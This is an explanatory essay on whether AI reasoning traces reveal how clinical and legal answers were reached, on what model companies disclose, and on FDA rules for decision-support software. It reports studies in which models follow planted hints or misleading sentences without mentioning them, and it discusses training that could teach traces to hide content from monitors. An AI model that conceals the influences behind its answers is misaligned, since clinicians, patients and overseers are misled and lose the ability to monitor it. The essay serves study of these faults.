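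Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's seems most worthwhile for clinicians when a mistake would be serious and they know something the AI may not. Xu and colleagues found that people did better than the AI on photographs with unusual symptoms or irrelevant features, while the AI did better when the signs of disease were subtle. They suggest that an assistant could give a short reason in routine cases and show more evidence, such as similar cases or conflicting features, when the clinician's diagnosis differs from its own. This would save time, but a clinician who made the same mistake as the AI would get no warning.

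Patients may have their own reasons to value a doctor assessing the case before looking at the AI's output. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants responded less favourably when a doctor used AI for diagnosis, unless the doctor had made an independent assessment first. Their willingness to follow the doctor's advice varied less.

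Lay people need something other than being asked to guess first. Xu and colleagues suggest showing them similar photographs, which encourage comparison. But in the experiment, all three photographs had the label that the AI had predicted, so they supported its answer even when it was wrong. Showing the most similar moles next to the most similar melanomas would let people compare the two diagnoses, much as a two-sided explanation does, but the experiment did not test this.

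Xu also told Columbia DBMI that a health assistant should sometimes tell people plainly not to rely on its answer and help them prepare questions for their doctor. A direct warning may work better than a confidence score. The people who saw the bare prediction also saw this score, and wrong labels still lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points.

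## Whether a trace shows how the answer was reached

In the skin experiment, GPT-4V had to justify a label that another model had chosen, so its bullet points could not report why that model chose it. A reasoning trace is more promising, because the model writes it first and builds the answer on it. The case for showing traces as a form of transparency assumes that a trace reports what produced the answer and that readers can find its faults, but both assumptions fail often enough to weaken it.

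### Planting a hint

Researchers can't directly look up what a model's answer depended on, so they introduce a cause and check whether the trace mentions it. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches where the trace mentions the hint.

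Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the rates from that study as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current assistants.

Young repeated the test on 12 openly available reasoning models with 498 exam questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

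DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, almost double its earlier rate. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge accepted looser acknowledgments. The scoring method alone can change the score substantially. Qwen3.5-27B scored 98.9% when Young first searched for matching phrases and sent only the unclear traces to judges, but 68.3% when a judge model assessed whether the reasoning in every trace depended on the hint. Presumably the model often mentioned the professor and then argued for C as if the professor had made no difference.

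Models also acknowledged some kinds of hints more often than others. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 53.9% of those presented as expert opinions and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Everyday influences in a clinic or law office, such as a senior colleague's view or an earlier diagnosis, look much more like the hints that models acknowledged less often.

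### Misleading sentences in medical questions

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. In one version, the sentence was a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong option. In the other, it was a bare statement that the wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose that option 5.2% of the time with no added sentence, 21.5% with the made-up claim and 48.6% with the bare statement. It largely ignored bare statements attributed to the patient, but not those attributed to a guideline or a senior doctor.

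For 1,153 of the questions, the researchers then checked whether the models' output mentioned the added sentence. For the two models with readable traces, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, only 2% to 19% of traces left it out. The replies that users would see left it out much more often.

| | Small DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that omit the made-up claim | 10% | 54% | 52% |
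| Share of those that give the planted answer | 9% | 15% | 2% |
| Replies that omit the bare statement | 73% | 93% | 87% |
| Share of those that give the planted answer | 88% | 72% | 61% |

Multiplying GPT-5.4's last two figures shows that about 53% of its replies to questions with a bare statement gave the planted answer without saying where it came from. This is the best evidence for showing full traces, which often contain a warning that the reply leaves out. But the trace figures cover every question, including those where the model mentioned the planted sentence only to reject it, so they may overstate how often traces reveal the cause when the model is misled.

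Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, found the same omission in the explanations that three commercial models gave with their answers. They added a wrong hint to 100 medical exam questions. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, and the other two models' almost never did. Claude followed the hint about as often as the others, so mentioning it did not prevent wrong answers, but it did give readers a chance to object.

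### A diagnosis taken from an old note

One exam question that Afolabi and colleagues used describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair. His neutrophils, the white blood cells that swallow bacteria, contain large pockets with microbes inside. The correct answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease, and the silver hair is a strong clue. One wrong option is leukocyte adhesion deficiency, in which white cells cannot easily leave the blood to reach infected tissue.

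Suppose a doctor at another hospital wrote "leukocyte adhesion deficiency" in the boy's record. The assistant answers Chediak-Higashi when given only the findings, but switches to the doctor's diagnosis when it is also given the record. In its trace, it writes that repeated bacterial infections in infancy suggest faulty neutrophils, and that leukocyte adhesion deficiency is an inherited neutrophil fault that causes such infections from an early age. This is all true, but the assistant leaves out both the doctor's note and the boy's hair.

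A paediatrician might notice the missing hair and reject the diagnosis, but she still would not learn that the assistant had taken it from the note. If she wanted a second opinion because she doubted the first doctor, she would think that two sources agreed, when the assistant had only repeated the first one. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that clinicians can copy a diagnostic error from one progress note to the next until it reads as confirmed history, so the same mistake may appear several times in the record an assistant uses.

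Reading the first few steps carefully may not reveal that a misleading sentence influenced the answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which the small DeepSeek-R1 model had followed such a sentence without mentioning it. They cut each trace at various points, attached the first part to the original question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. When the sentence was a made-up clinical claim, half of the completions reached the planted answer once the model had about 35% of the trace. With a bare statement, it took about 72%, so such a trace can look neutral until shortly before the conclusion. The researchers had no traces from questions without a misleading sentence for comparison, and models may commit to an answer late in those too.

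### What a trace predicts about the next patient

If a trace gives the model's real reasons for an answer, it should also help someone predict what the model would do with a slightly different patient. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small reasoning models, using other models as the predictors. The tasks included predicting diabetes and heart disease from patients' records. The paper measured how much of the gap to perfect prediction the trace closed. For example, if predictors were right 60% of the time without the trace and 72% with it, the trace would have closed 30% of the gap.

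The actual figures were 30% to 38%, so the traces were informative but far from complete. Some of the gap could not be closed, because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. But when changing the patient changed the model's answer, predictors did 2 to 3 points worse with the trace than without it. Clinicians would most want to understand these cases, because they need to know which facts would change the advice.

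The researchers also trained the models to write shorter traces, and after one kind of training, the reasons in Olmo3-7B's traces no longer reliably matched its answers. Before the training, the model answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the rest, and its traces listed glucose as the deciding factor. Afterwards, it answered yes for about half of the patients with slightly raised glucose and a quarter of those with normal glucose, but its traces still listed slightly raised glucose as the main risk factor.

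Some training methods shortened traces by 40% to 65% without making them less useful for prediction. The researchers also added remarks to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong option. The retrained models mostly revealed the influence of these remarks as often as before, except after very heavy shortening. A developer who finds full traces too long for users could therefore train the model to write less, instead of using a second model to summarise them.

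### Named authorities in legal reasoning

A legal argument usually names the statute, case or clause it relies on, and readers naturally assume that the conclusion depends on it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested this assumption by keeping the facts of a case the same and changing the authority. In the paper's example, prison staff have read a detainee's private medical letters. The model must decide whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violates Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment.

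Seven openly available models, mostly ordinary ones prompted to reason step by step, were instructed to name the right authority and did so in 67% to 100% of their explanations. Their verdicts changed much less often. In the human rights cases, 31% to 59% of verdicts changed with the first pair of articles. That proves little by itself, because the same verdict can be correct under both articles.

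A cleaner test used confidentiality agreements. For each model, the correct answer differed between two contractual obligations in 12 cases, and the model's verdict changed in 50% to 67% of them. Sadhu and colleagues take this as support for their view that naming an authority is a poor sign that the verdict depends on it. But ordinary mistakes could explain the whole result. If a model considers each obligation, is right with probability $a$ each time, and makes independent errors, its two verdicts will differ with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. The models' accuracy on these agreements ranged from 58% to 77%, so their verdicts would be expected to differ in 51% to 64% of cases.

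In another test, the researchers replaced the name of a cited American case with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text alone. The models' choice of legal rule changed at most 22% of the time. This is reasonable, since the content of a precedent should matter more than its name. But the experiments also show that a model can easily produce the right name. A lawyer who sees the correct article in a trace knows where to look, but still doesn't know whether the model applied it properly.

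### Right answers with false steps

A trace can also lead to the right answer through a false claim. Suppose someone asks whether a patient on simvastatin can take azithromycin, and the model reasons that she can because no macrolide blocks CYP3A4. She can, but the reason is wrong, because clarithromycin is a macrolide that does block CYP3A4. A junior doctor who remembers the model's reason may later prescribe clarithromycin to a patient on simvastatin.

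A false claim in a trace is a different fault from leaving out the cause of the answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a trace can accurately record flawed reasoning, or reach a right answer by a derivation the model never used. If the model relied on the false claim about macrolides, the trace is faithful and the reader has found a real weakness in the model's reasoning. If the answer came from memorized information that azithromycin is safe with statins, the false claim played no part in it.

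The reasoning a model writes for a medical question may often play no part in producing the answer. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions and found that corrupting the written reasoning typically left accuracy unchanged. Prompting the models to reason was no more accurate than asking for the answer directly. By contrast, answers to the mathematics problems that He and colleagues used depended heavily on the trace. If medical answers rely more on recall, the written steps are less likely to have produced them.

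The same researchers edited clinically meaningful details in the questions, and in 72.9% of cases the models neither incorporated the new detail into their reasoning nor changed their answer. Two clinicians judged that the original answer remained defensible after nearly all of these edits, so keeping it was usually reasonable, but the reasoning should have addressed the new detail.

Afolabi and colleagues report a similar but weaker finding. They blanked out the details a model had quoted to support its diagnosis, one at a time, and the answer changed only about 10% of the time. They see this as a sign that the stated reasons often did not determine the answer. But a good diagnosis rests on several findings, so removing one may not change the answer even if the model used it. Without the boy's silver hair, for example, his light skin and unusual neutrophils would still point to Chediak-Higashi.

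### What a summary leaves out

Summarizing a trace can also introduce errors, because the model that writes the summary may drop or distort parts of the trace. There is little evidence on this, partly because outsiders rarely see a commercial model's full trace next to its summary. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the summaries for several Claude models were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning. In 9 of 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 on competition mathematics problems, the model stated the answer before deriving it. A summary that presented only the derivation would mislead the reader about how the model reached the answer.

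A summary should keep the parts of the trace that would make a reader doubt the answer, but being shorter doesn't in itself make it distorted. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found signs of the hint in 93% of gpt-oss-120b's traces and in none of its visible replies. A summary that kept the hint could be more useful than the full trace because the reader would find the hint faster. If the summary included only the argument for the answer, it would be as uninformative as the reply.

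Even full traces may cover less of the work in newer models, because these models may do more of it without writing it down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that, without writing any reasoning, this 2026 model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

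### Whether readers notice flawed steps

A faithful trace helps only if readers notice its errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 online workers each saw a picture and a short description of a situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and a step-by-step explanation. Some explanations were sound, and the researchers had planted one kind of error in the others. Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

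| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People caught most contradictions and inventions, but missed about 60% of the omissions. Since 15.5% also reported an error in sound explanations, some of those who flagged an omission were probably guessing. Omissions were also the most common error in unaltered explanations from six models.

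An unmentioned cue is also an omission, and probably a harder one to notice. The participants had the whole scenario in front of them and a direct question about errors, whereas the paediatrician would have to notice, unprompted, that the trace leaves out a note she may never have read.

The paper concludes that agreement with the verdict was the dominant influence on trust, even when the reasoning was flawed. Ratings of agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82), but this does not show that one caused the other, and people gave the two ratings consecutively, in answer to rather similar questions. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99 on average, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the rating for sound explanations. The main problem seems to be that many readers never find the error and have little reason to look for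 one when they already like the verdict.

Confident wording made people less likely to find errors in an explanation. They reported errors in 40.5% of explanations with phrases such as "it is evident that", compared with 50.4% of those with words like "might" and "perhaps". A summary that removes hedging words from a model's reasoning could therefore make mistakes harder to catch, even if it keeps every step.

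These were edited explanations of moral questions, not medical or legal traces. A doctor would know more about her subject than the workers did about theirs, but a full trace is much longer, and recognising its errors may take expertise.

A hospital might gain more from having software check every full trace than from showing the traces to its staff, because software may spot problems that a busy clinician would miss. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, look for signs that something other than the clinical evidence had steered an answer. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unaffected answers, it caught 46% of the misled answers from gpt-oss-120b's traces, and 78% once the researchers had described what to look for. It never caught more than 32% from the visible replies. The 78% is probably an overestimate because the researchers wrote the description using the same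 data.

### Checking the argument on its merits

Supporters of showing reasoning can reply that the model's actual reasons for its answer don't matter. A judge reads the authorities to decide whether a barrister's argument is sound, regardless of how the barrister came to believe it or any private doubts the barrister has. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) likewise treats a trace's validity and its faithfulness as separate questions.

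The reply is right when the reader can verify the premises, as the pharmacist can with clarithromycin, and knows the facts that the argument leaves out. The other side's brief helps a judge learn those facts. In the boy's case, an opponent would have pointed out the silver hair. An assistant's user has no opposing brief, although an explanation that presents both sides can partly replace one. Patients and people without a lawyer often cannot verify the premises either, so the comparison with a judge mostly fails for them.

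Checking the argument also fails when the reader needs to know where the answer came from. The paediatrician wanted an independent opinion, and she could not have learned from the argument that this one wasn't independent. Similarly, someone who contests a decision may disprove the stated reason and find that the assistant's answer stays the same because something else produced it.

Bias is even harder to find this way. Suppose an assistant screens applications for legal aid and gives a valid reason for each refusal, such as a missing document, but overlooks the same problem when the applicant belongs to a favoured group. Each refusal would be valid when checked on its own. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models mentioned planted cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for ordinary models. Its own comparison of two models suggests that this advantage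 may not extend to biases learned in training, such as those involving race. To find such a bias, somebody has to run the same case again with the applicant's ethnicity changed and compare the answers. A developer or an auditor can do that, but a refused applicant has only a single trace.

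## What model companies let users see

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release full reasoning traces from their main models, so legal aid software built on one of them could show a refused applicant a summary at most.

The model company decides what text it sends back through its programming interface (API), which other firms' software uses to reach the model. The builder, the firm that makes the clinical or legal product, then decides how much of that text the user sees. In a consumer app such as ChatGPT, the model company makes both decisions.

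### How the policies developed

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning traces and showed ChatGPT users a summary instead. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Its app displayed the trace as the model wrote it, and DeepSeek told builders that they could "view, display, and distill" the text, which means they could use it to train another model. By May, builders could get summaries from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini through the API, according to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025).

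Anthropic has since moved towards showing less reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers get a summary by default from Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. From Opus 4.7 onwards, they get no reasoning text unless they ask for it.

### Defaults in late 2026

The three large American companies now have almost the same API policy. With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI returns only the answer unless the builder requests a summary of the reasoning, and the builder may first have to verify its organisation. Anthropic also returns only the answer by default with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. A different model writes its summaries, and no setting returns the full reasoning trace. Google's *Gemini thinking* covers Gemini 4 Argon, which also returns only the answer by default. Builders can turn on summaries, but some come back empty, for instance when a request is so simple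 that the model hardly reasoned. This could well happen with a short question about a drug interaction.

Companies that release their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them, treat traces differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro returns the trace in a separate field beside the answer whenever its reasoning is switched on, as DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* explains. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, returns the full trace, and Moonshot AI requires builders to send it back with the next message, according to its *use thinking effort*. OpenAI gives builders the full traces of its open-weight gpt-oss models, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) advises against showing them to end users.

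| Model, through the API | Full trace | Summary | Builder gets by default | What the builder can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Never | On request | Answer only | Can turn on summaries, sometimes only after verification |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Never | On request | Answer only | Can turn on summaries |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Never | On request, sometimes empty | Answer only | Can turn on summaries |
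| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes, when reasoning is on | Builder has to make one | Answer and full trace when reasoning is on | Can show, condense or hide the trace |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Yes | Builder has to make one | Answer and full trace | Can show, condense or hide the trace |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Yes | Builder has to make one | Answer and full trace | Can show, condense or hide the trace, but OpenAI advises against showing it |

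End users can't change these settings unless the builder gives them a way to. A clinician who sees no reasoning in a product built on Claude therefore can't tell whether the builder decided against summaries or never changed the default.

The companies publish less about their consumer apps. In 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT showed users a reasoning summary after a second model had reviewed it and blocked harmful content. Anthropic's and Google's developer pages do not cover the Claude and Gemini apps, although Palod and colleagues noted that both companies appear to show users summaries. DeepSeek's app showed its reasoning openly in early 2025, but that is weak evidence of what users see now because DeepSeek's pages do not cover the app either.

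A company can also change what it shows without warning. In July 2026, users complained in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, that summaries had disappeared from the company's coding tool, Codex. One user gave the model GPT-5.6 Luna the same counterfeit-coin puzzle through Codex and through the paid API, asking for a detailed summary both times. Codex returned five headings, such as "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle", while the API returned whole paragraphs. The user found no announcement of the change in Codex's release history. The user ran each test only once, but a hospital that trains its staff to read summaries should probably ask for advance notice of changes in its contract.

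Individual summaries can go missing too. In another forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply apparently from OpenAI staff describes this as expected with the older o3 model, particularly when the builder has given the model tools, which a legal assistant needs to search case law. The reply also mentions improvements for GPT-5 models, so the problem may be rarer now.

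### Harmful content and hidden instructions

OpenAI gives builders two reasons for hiding gpt-oss reasoning traces from end users. A trace may contain harmful content, and it may reveal information the builder did not mean to share, such as the instructions it gave the model.

The worry about harmful content makes most sense for a public chatbot, where the trace might contain instructions for making a poison even if the model then refuses to give them to the user. Hospital pharmacists have to ask about toxic doses, and solicitors in family cases have to read accounts of violence, so a filter designed for the public could remove the sentences they need most. In a clinic, the greater danger is a wrong medical claim that nobody has checked, and that is a stronger reason to hide traces from patients than from staff.

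Keeping instructions secret mostly protects the builder. Suppose a hospital has told its assistant to recommend the cheaper of two drugs unless the patient's record gives a reason not to. A doctor who reads this rule in a reasoning trace can weigh the advice better. If the hospital had already told its doctors about the rule, the trace wouldn't reveal a secret. Some instructions do need to stay private, such as rules for detecting fraudulent prescriptions, but builders have much less to hide if they write instructions they would be willing to show users.

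### Copying by competitors

A rival can train its own model on another company's reasoning traces, a practice called distillation that DeepSeek once invited. OpenAI describes some of its restrictions on reasoning as "safeguards against distillation". Anthropic writes that summaries prevent misuse but doesn't specify what kind. Requests to its newest models to reproduce their internal reasoning in the reply may also be refused.

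This is a good commercial reason, but it doesn't help a clinic or law firm, and it can disrupt ordinary work. OpenAI lets the model reuse its reasoning later in a conversation, in a form the builder can't read. Starting with GPT-6.2, the API deletes that reasoning if the builder edits an earlier part of the conversation or if the code identifying the end user changes. Suppose a product gives each doctor a separate code, and a night doctor takes over a conversation from a day doctor. The model can still read the earlier messages but no longer has the reasoning behind them. If the night doctor asks why the model ruled out a pulmonary embolism, the model can only write an explanation after the fact.

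The same thing can happen without any safeguard against copying. According to DeepSeek's Chinese-language page *thinking mode*, its API ignores the traces of earlier turns unless the builder has given the model tools. A patient who asks a DeepSeek-based chatbot without tools "why did you say that?" will get a fluent reply from a model that no longer has its original trace. Builders who want to offer a "why?" button should check whether the model still has its reasoning when the user presses the button.

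### Delay and clutter

Anthropic's main argument for leaving out reasoning summaries is that the answer starts to arrive sooner, because the server does not have to send reasoning text first. But the model still does all its reasoning, and the builder still pays for it. Anthropic describes the delay from writing summaries as minimal, so the time saved is probably small and would hardly matter to a solicitor reviewing a lease, though it might matter to a paramedic.

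OpenAI says a reasoning trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a 20,000-token trace has around 15,000 words. Reading it at 240 words a minute would take about an hour, which is longer than any clinician can spend checking one answer about antibiotics.

Much of the text would also be useless to her. Google Cloud publishes a sample reply in which gpt-oss-120b introduces itself, and the trace includes the remarks "There's no request for disallowed content" and "We should avoid disallowed content. It's fine." Summaries can be just as unhelpful. In OpenAI's example, the model names the capital of France in one sentence, but the summary is a paragraph that discusses mentioning Paris's culture because "it might be nice to add just a hint of that charm".

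The best reason not to show every user a full trace is clutter, which a product can deal with by keeping the trace collapsed until someone opens it or by showing it only to the people who investigate errors. Google advises developers to study summaries of a model's reasoning when it gives an unexpected answer, and a hospital investigating a medication error needs to do so at least as much.

### Training traces to please readers

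Companies also have a safety reason to hide traces from users. Monitoring software can check a model's trace for signs of bad behaviour, and OpenAI reports that it has worked to preserve this kind of monitoring. If millions of users read and rated traces, a company would be tempted to train the model to write traces that people like. The model could then learn to leave out the parts people dislike without changing its behaviour.

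DeepSeek applied a mild form of this pressure when it rewarded R1 for keeping its traces in one language. Training on users' ratings would apply much more of it. That training would probably produce traces that read like after-the-fact explanations, which readers in the experiment by Palod and colleagues found more helpful than full traces.

This is a strong argument for a model company but a weaker one for a hospital. Showing a trace to a doctor causes the harm only if her reactions are used to train the model, and a hospital can forbid that in its contract or run an open-weight model itself. A company can also train the model that writes the summaries to be clear and polite while leaving the traces alone. Anthropic's arrangement would allow this, since the reasoning model never receives the summary.

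### What a builder can check

None of the closed models lets a builder compare a summary with the trace behind it. OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens, so the builder knows roughly how much text is missing. In the counterfeit coin test, the API counted 2,588 tokens, or about 1,900 words. The count doesn't show whether the missing text included a doubt about the answer, and a summary that looks detailed may leave out the reasons for the answer. The sample paragraph that the forum user posted from the API's "detailed" summary is about how to word the solution, not why it works.

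A builder could instead ask a closed model to give its reasons in the reply. Asking for the clinical grounds and sources for a recommendation is an ordinary request, but Claude Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5 might refuse an instruction such as "show all your internal reasoning". Builders also can't turn off these models' hidden reasoning. With Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, they can turn it off at most settings and have the model reason step by step in its reply. The user would then see all the working the model wrote down, but might get a worse answer than from a larger model.

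When summaries are off by default, a clinic that never asked for them will have no readable record of the model's reasoning if a patient complains six months later. The clinic may have an encrypted copy of the trace, but only the model company can decode it. Running the question again would produce a new trace and possibly a different answer.

A builder using an open-weight model has access to the full reasoning traces. It can write its own summaries, compare a sample of them with the traces, and add whatever they leave out. It can also use software to check every trace for signs that something other than the evidence influenced the answer. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment, this check worked better on traces than on visible replies. With a closed model, only the model company can run it on full traces.

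The builder also has to do work that a closed model would not require. Kimi K3.1 Pro has to be sent its earlier traces with each new message, so a product built on it must store them even if users never see them. Anyone who can read the stored conversations can read the traces too. Some systems also return the trace and the answer together. According to Google Cloud, when customers turn on reasoning in the DeepSeek-V3.1 model it hosts, the answer field contains the trace, then a marker, then the answer. To hide the trace, the builder's software has to find the marker and delete everything before it.

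### A trace that repeats a patient's record

Suppose a woman who started the antidepressant sertraline two weeks ago writes to her clinic's assistant. She is exhausted, wakes up sweating, and wants to know whether the tablets are the cause. The clinic has built the assistant on an open-weight model and given it access to her record. The record includes a note that her sister rang in confidence, worried about how much the patient was drinking.

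The trace starts with sertraline, which commonly causes both tiredness and sweating. Lymphoma, a cancer that can cause drenching night sweats, comes next and is dismissed because last week's blood count was normal. The trace then covers the sister's call, with a note that heavy drinking could also explain the symptoms and that the patient must not find out about the call. In the answer, the patient reads that these are common side effects in the first weeks and that she should contact the clinic if they continue.

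If the clinic shows the patient the full trace, she learns about her sister's call. She also reads that the model considered cancer and ruled it out, which may frighten her but might also prompt her to go back if the sweating doesn't stop. The clinic could instruct the model never to mention confidential notes, but models often restate their instructions while they reason, and a line like "I must not mention the sister's call" would reveal the call.

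The line about lymphoma is the most valuable part of the trace for the patient's doctor. The model dismissed lymphoma because the blood count was normal, but a normal count does not rule it out. The doctor can ask about weight loss and feel for swollen lymph nodes. If she had read only the answer, which is reasonable but incomplete, she would not have known that the model had considered cancer. The mention of the sister's call reveals nothing new to a doctor who can already open the record, but it might reveal something private to a student or receptionist using the same screen.

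A general-purpose summary would not reliably solve this. The filter OpenAI describes for ChatGPT blocks harmful content, and a worried relative's phone call isn't harmful in that sense. The filter would need the clinic's rules to identify the call as confidential. A clinic that writes its own summaries could instruct the summarising model to leave out anything a third party said. It could also ask for separate patient and doctor versions, and include rejected diagnoses and the reasons for rejecting them only in the doctor's. Because the clinic has the full traces, it could test these instructions before any patient sees a summary. With a closed model, the clinic could remove the sister's call from a summary that mentioned it, but if the summary did not mention the call, the clinic would not know whether it had influenced the answer.

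The safest way to protect the sister is to keep the note about her call out of what the model reads when it answers the patient. Then the trace can't repeat the note, and the answer can't hint at it with a pointed remark about alcohol. But if drinking is the cause, the assistant will miss it, so a doctor who has read the note needs to follow up. Nothing similar works for the rejected diagnosis, because the model generates that diagnosis itself.

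A law firm could suffer a worse accident. An assistant drafting a settlement letter to the other side might note in its trace that the client is asking for £60,000 but would accept £40,000. If the firm's software receives the trace and the letter in the same field and fails to find the marker between them, both may end up in the draft. A solicitor who checks only the last page before sending it would give away her client's position. A closed model that returns only the answer can't cause this accident, which is an advantage for a small firm without its own engineers.

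## Clinical assistants and the US test of independent review

In the United States, what a clinical assistant displays can determine whether the law treats it as a medical device. A company may need the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear or approve a device before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives information or recommendations about care. The exemption covers only software for health professionals, and only if they can check the software's recommendations for themselves.

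The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The agency published it on 6 January and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Unlike the statute's criteria, the guidance is not binding, so a company can meet those criteria in a way the agency doesn't mention.

### Who and what the exemption covers

Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

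1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings and continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to enable the professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on any of them to diagnose or treat an individual patient.

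A good explanation helps software meet only the last of these criteria. An app that assesses photographs of moles is a device however well it explains its answers, because the FDA treats any picture that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image.

If a pharmacist asks an assistant whether a patient on simvastatin can take clarithromycin, the assistant is performing a function that the FDA lists as exempt from regulation as a device, provided the pharmacist can review the basis of the answer. The FDA recommends that such software link directly to a trusted, current source, such as the official drug label. An assistant made for patients is a device even if it gives the same answer to the same question. An explanation can therefore replace FDA review only when the reader is a professional.

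The FDA does not, however, police every health chatbot. The criteria depend on a product's intended use, which is harder to determine for a general-purpose assistant, and the agency chooses not to enforce the device rules for some low-risk software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the January guidance set no new policy for chatbots or symptom checkers used by patients.

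The agency also relaxed its position on single answers. Its 2022 guidance in effect required software to offer a list of options. The agency still reads the law that way, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Covington notes that the agency does not explain how a developer should decide when only one is appropriate. This matters for language models, which tend to give one answer. A list isn't necessarily safer, though, since the radiologists who saw GPT-4's ranked lists mostly accepted the first entry.

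### What the FDA recommends showing

The FDA recommends that a company seeking to meet the independent-review criterion state what its software is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients. The company should also say what medical information the software needs, how to obtain it and how good it has to be. It should describe in plain language how it developed and tested the software, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of any clinical studies, in enough detail for a doctor to judge whether the software suits her patients.

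All of this can go in the product's documentation. The last recommendation is that the output itself should give relevant facts about the individual patient and point out unknowns, such as a missing or implausible test result. The agency adds that professionals benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to a guideline's criteria.

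Two of the agency's examples fail the test and count as devices. One recommends follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developer discloses that it trained the product on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but doctors can't find out which information the product takes from the record, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. The other ranks drugs for depression using a database of clinical studies. It discloses which patient information it uses, but doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

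The depression example sets a high standard for assistants that cite medical papers. A doctor who can open only an abstract does not have the full report, and she can't tell from a list of citations which study included patients like hers. A model that answers without looking anything up would do even worse.

The agency also warns against information overload and recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available. A full trace instead presents information in the order the model wrote it.

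### Time pressure and automation bias

Software meant for urgent decisions can't be exempt, whatever it shows the user. The FDA reasons that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation in an emergency, so software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is a device. In 2022, the agency based this exclusion on the criterion about recommendations. It now bases the exclusion on the criterion about independent review, which fits better, but Covington observes that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical".

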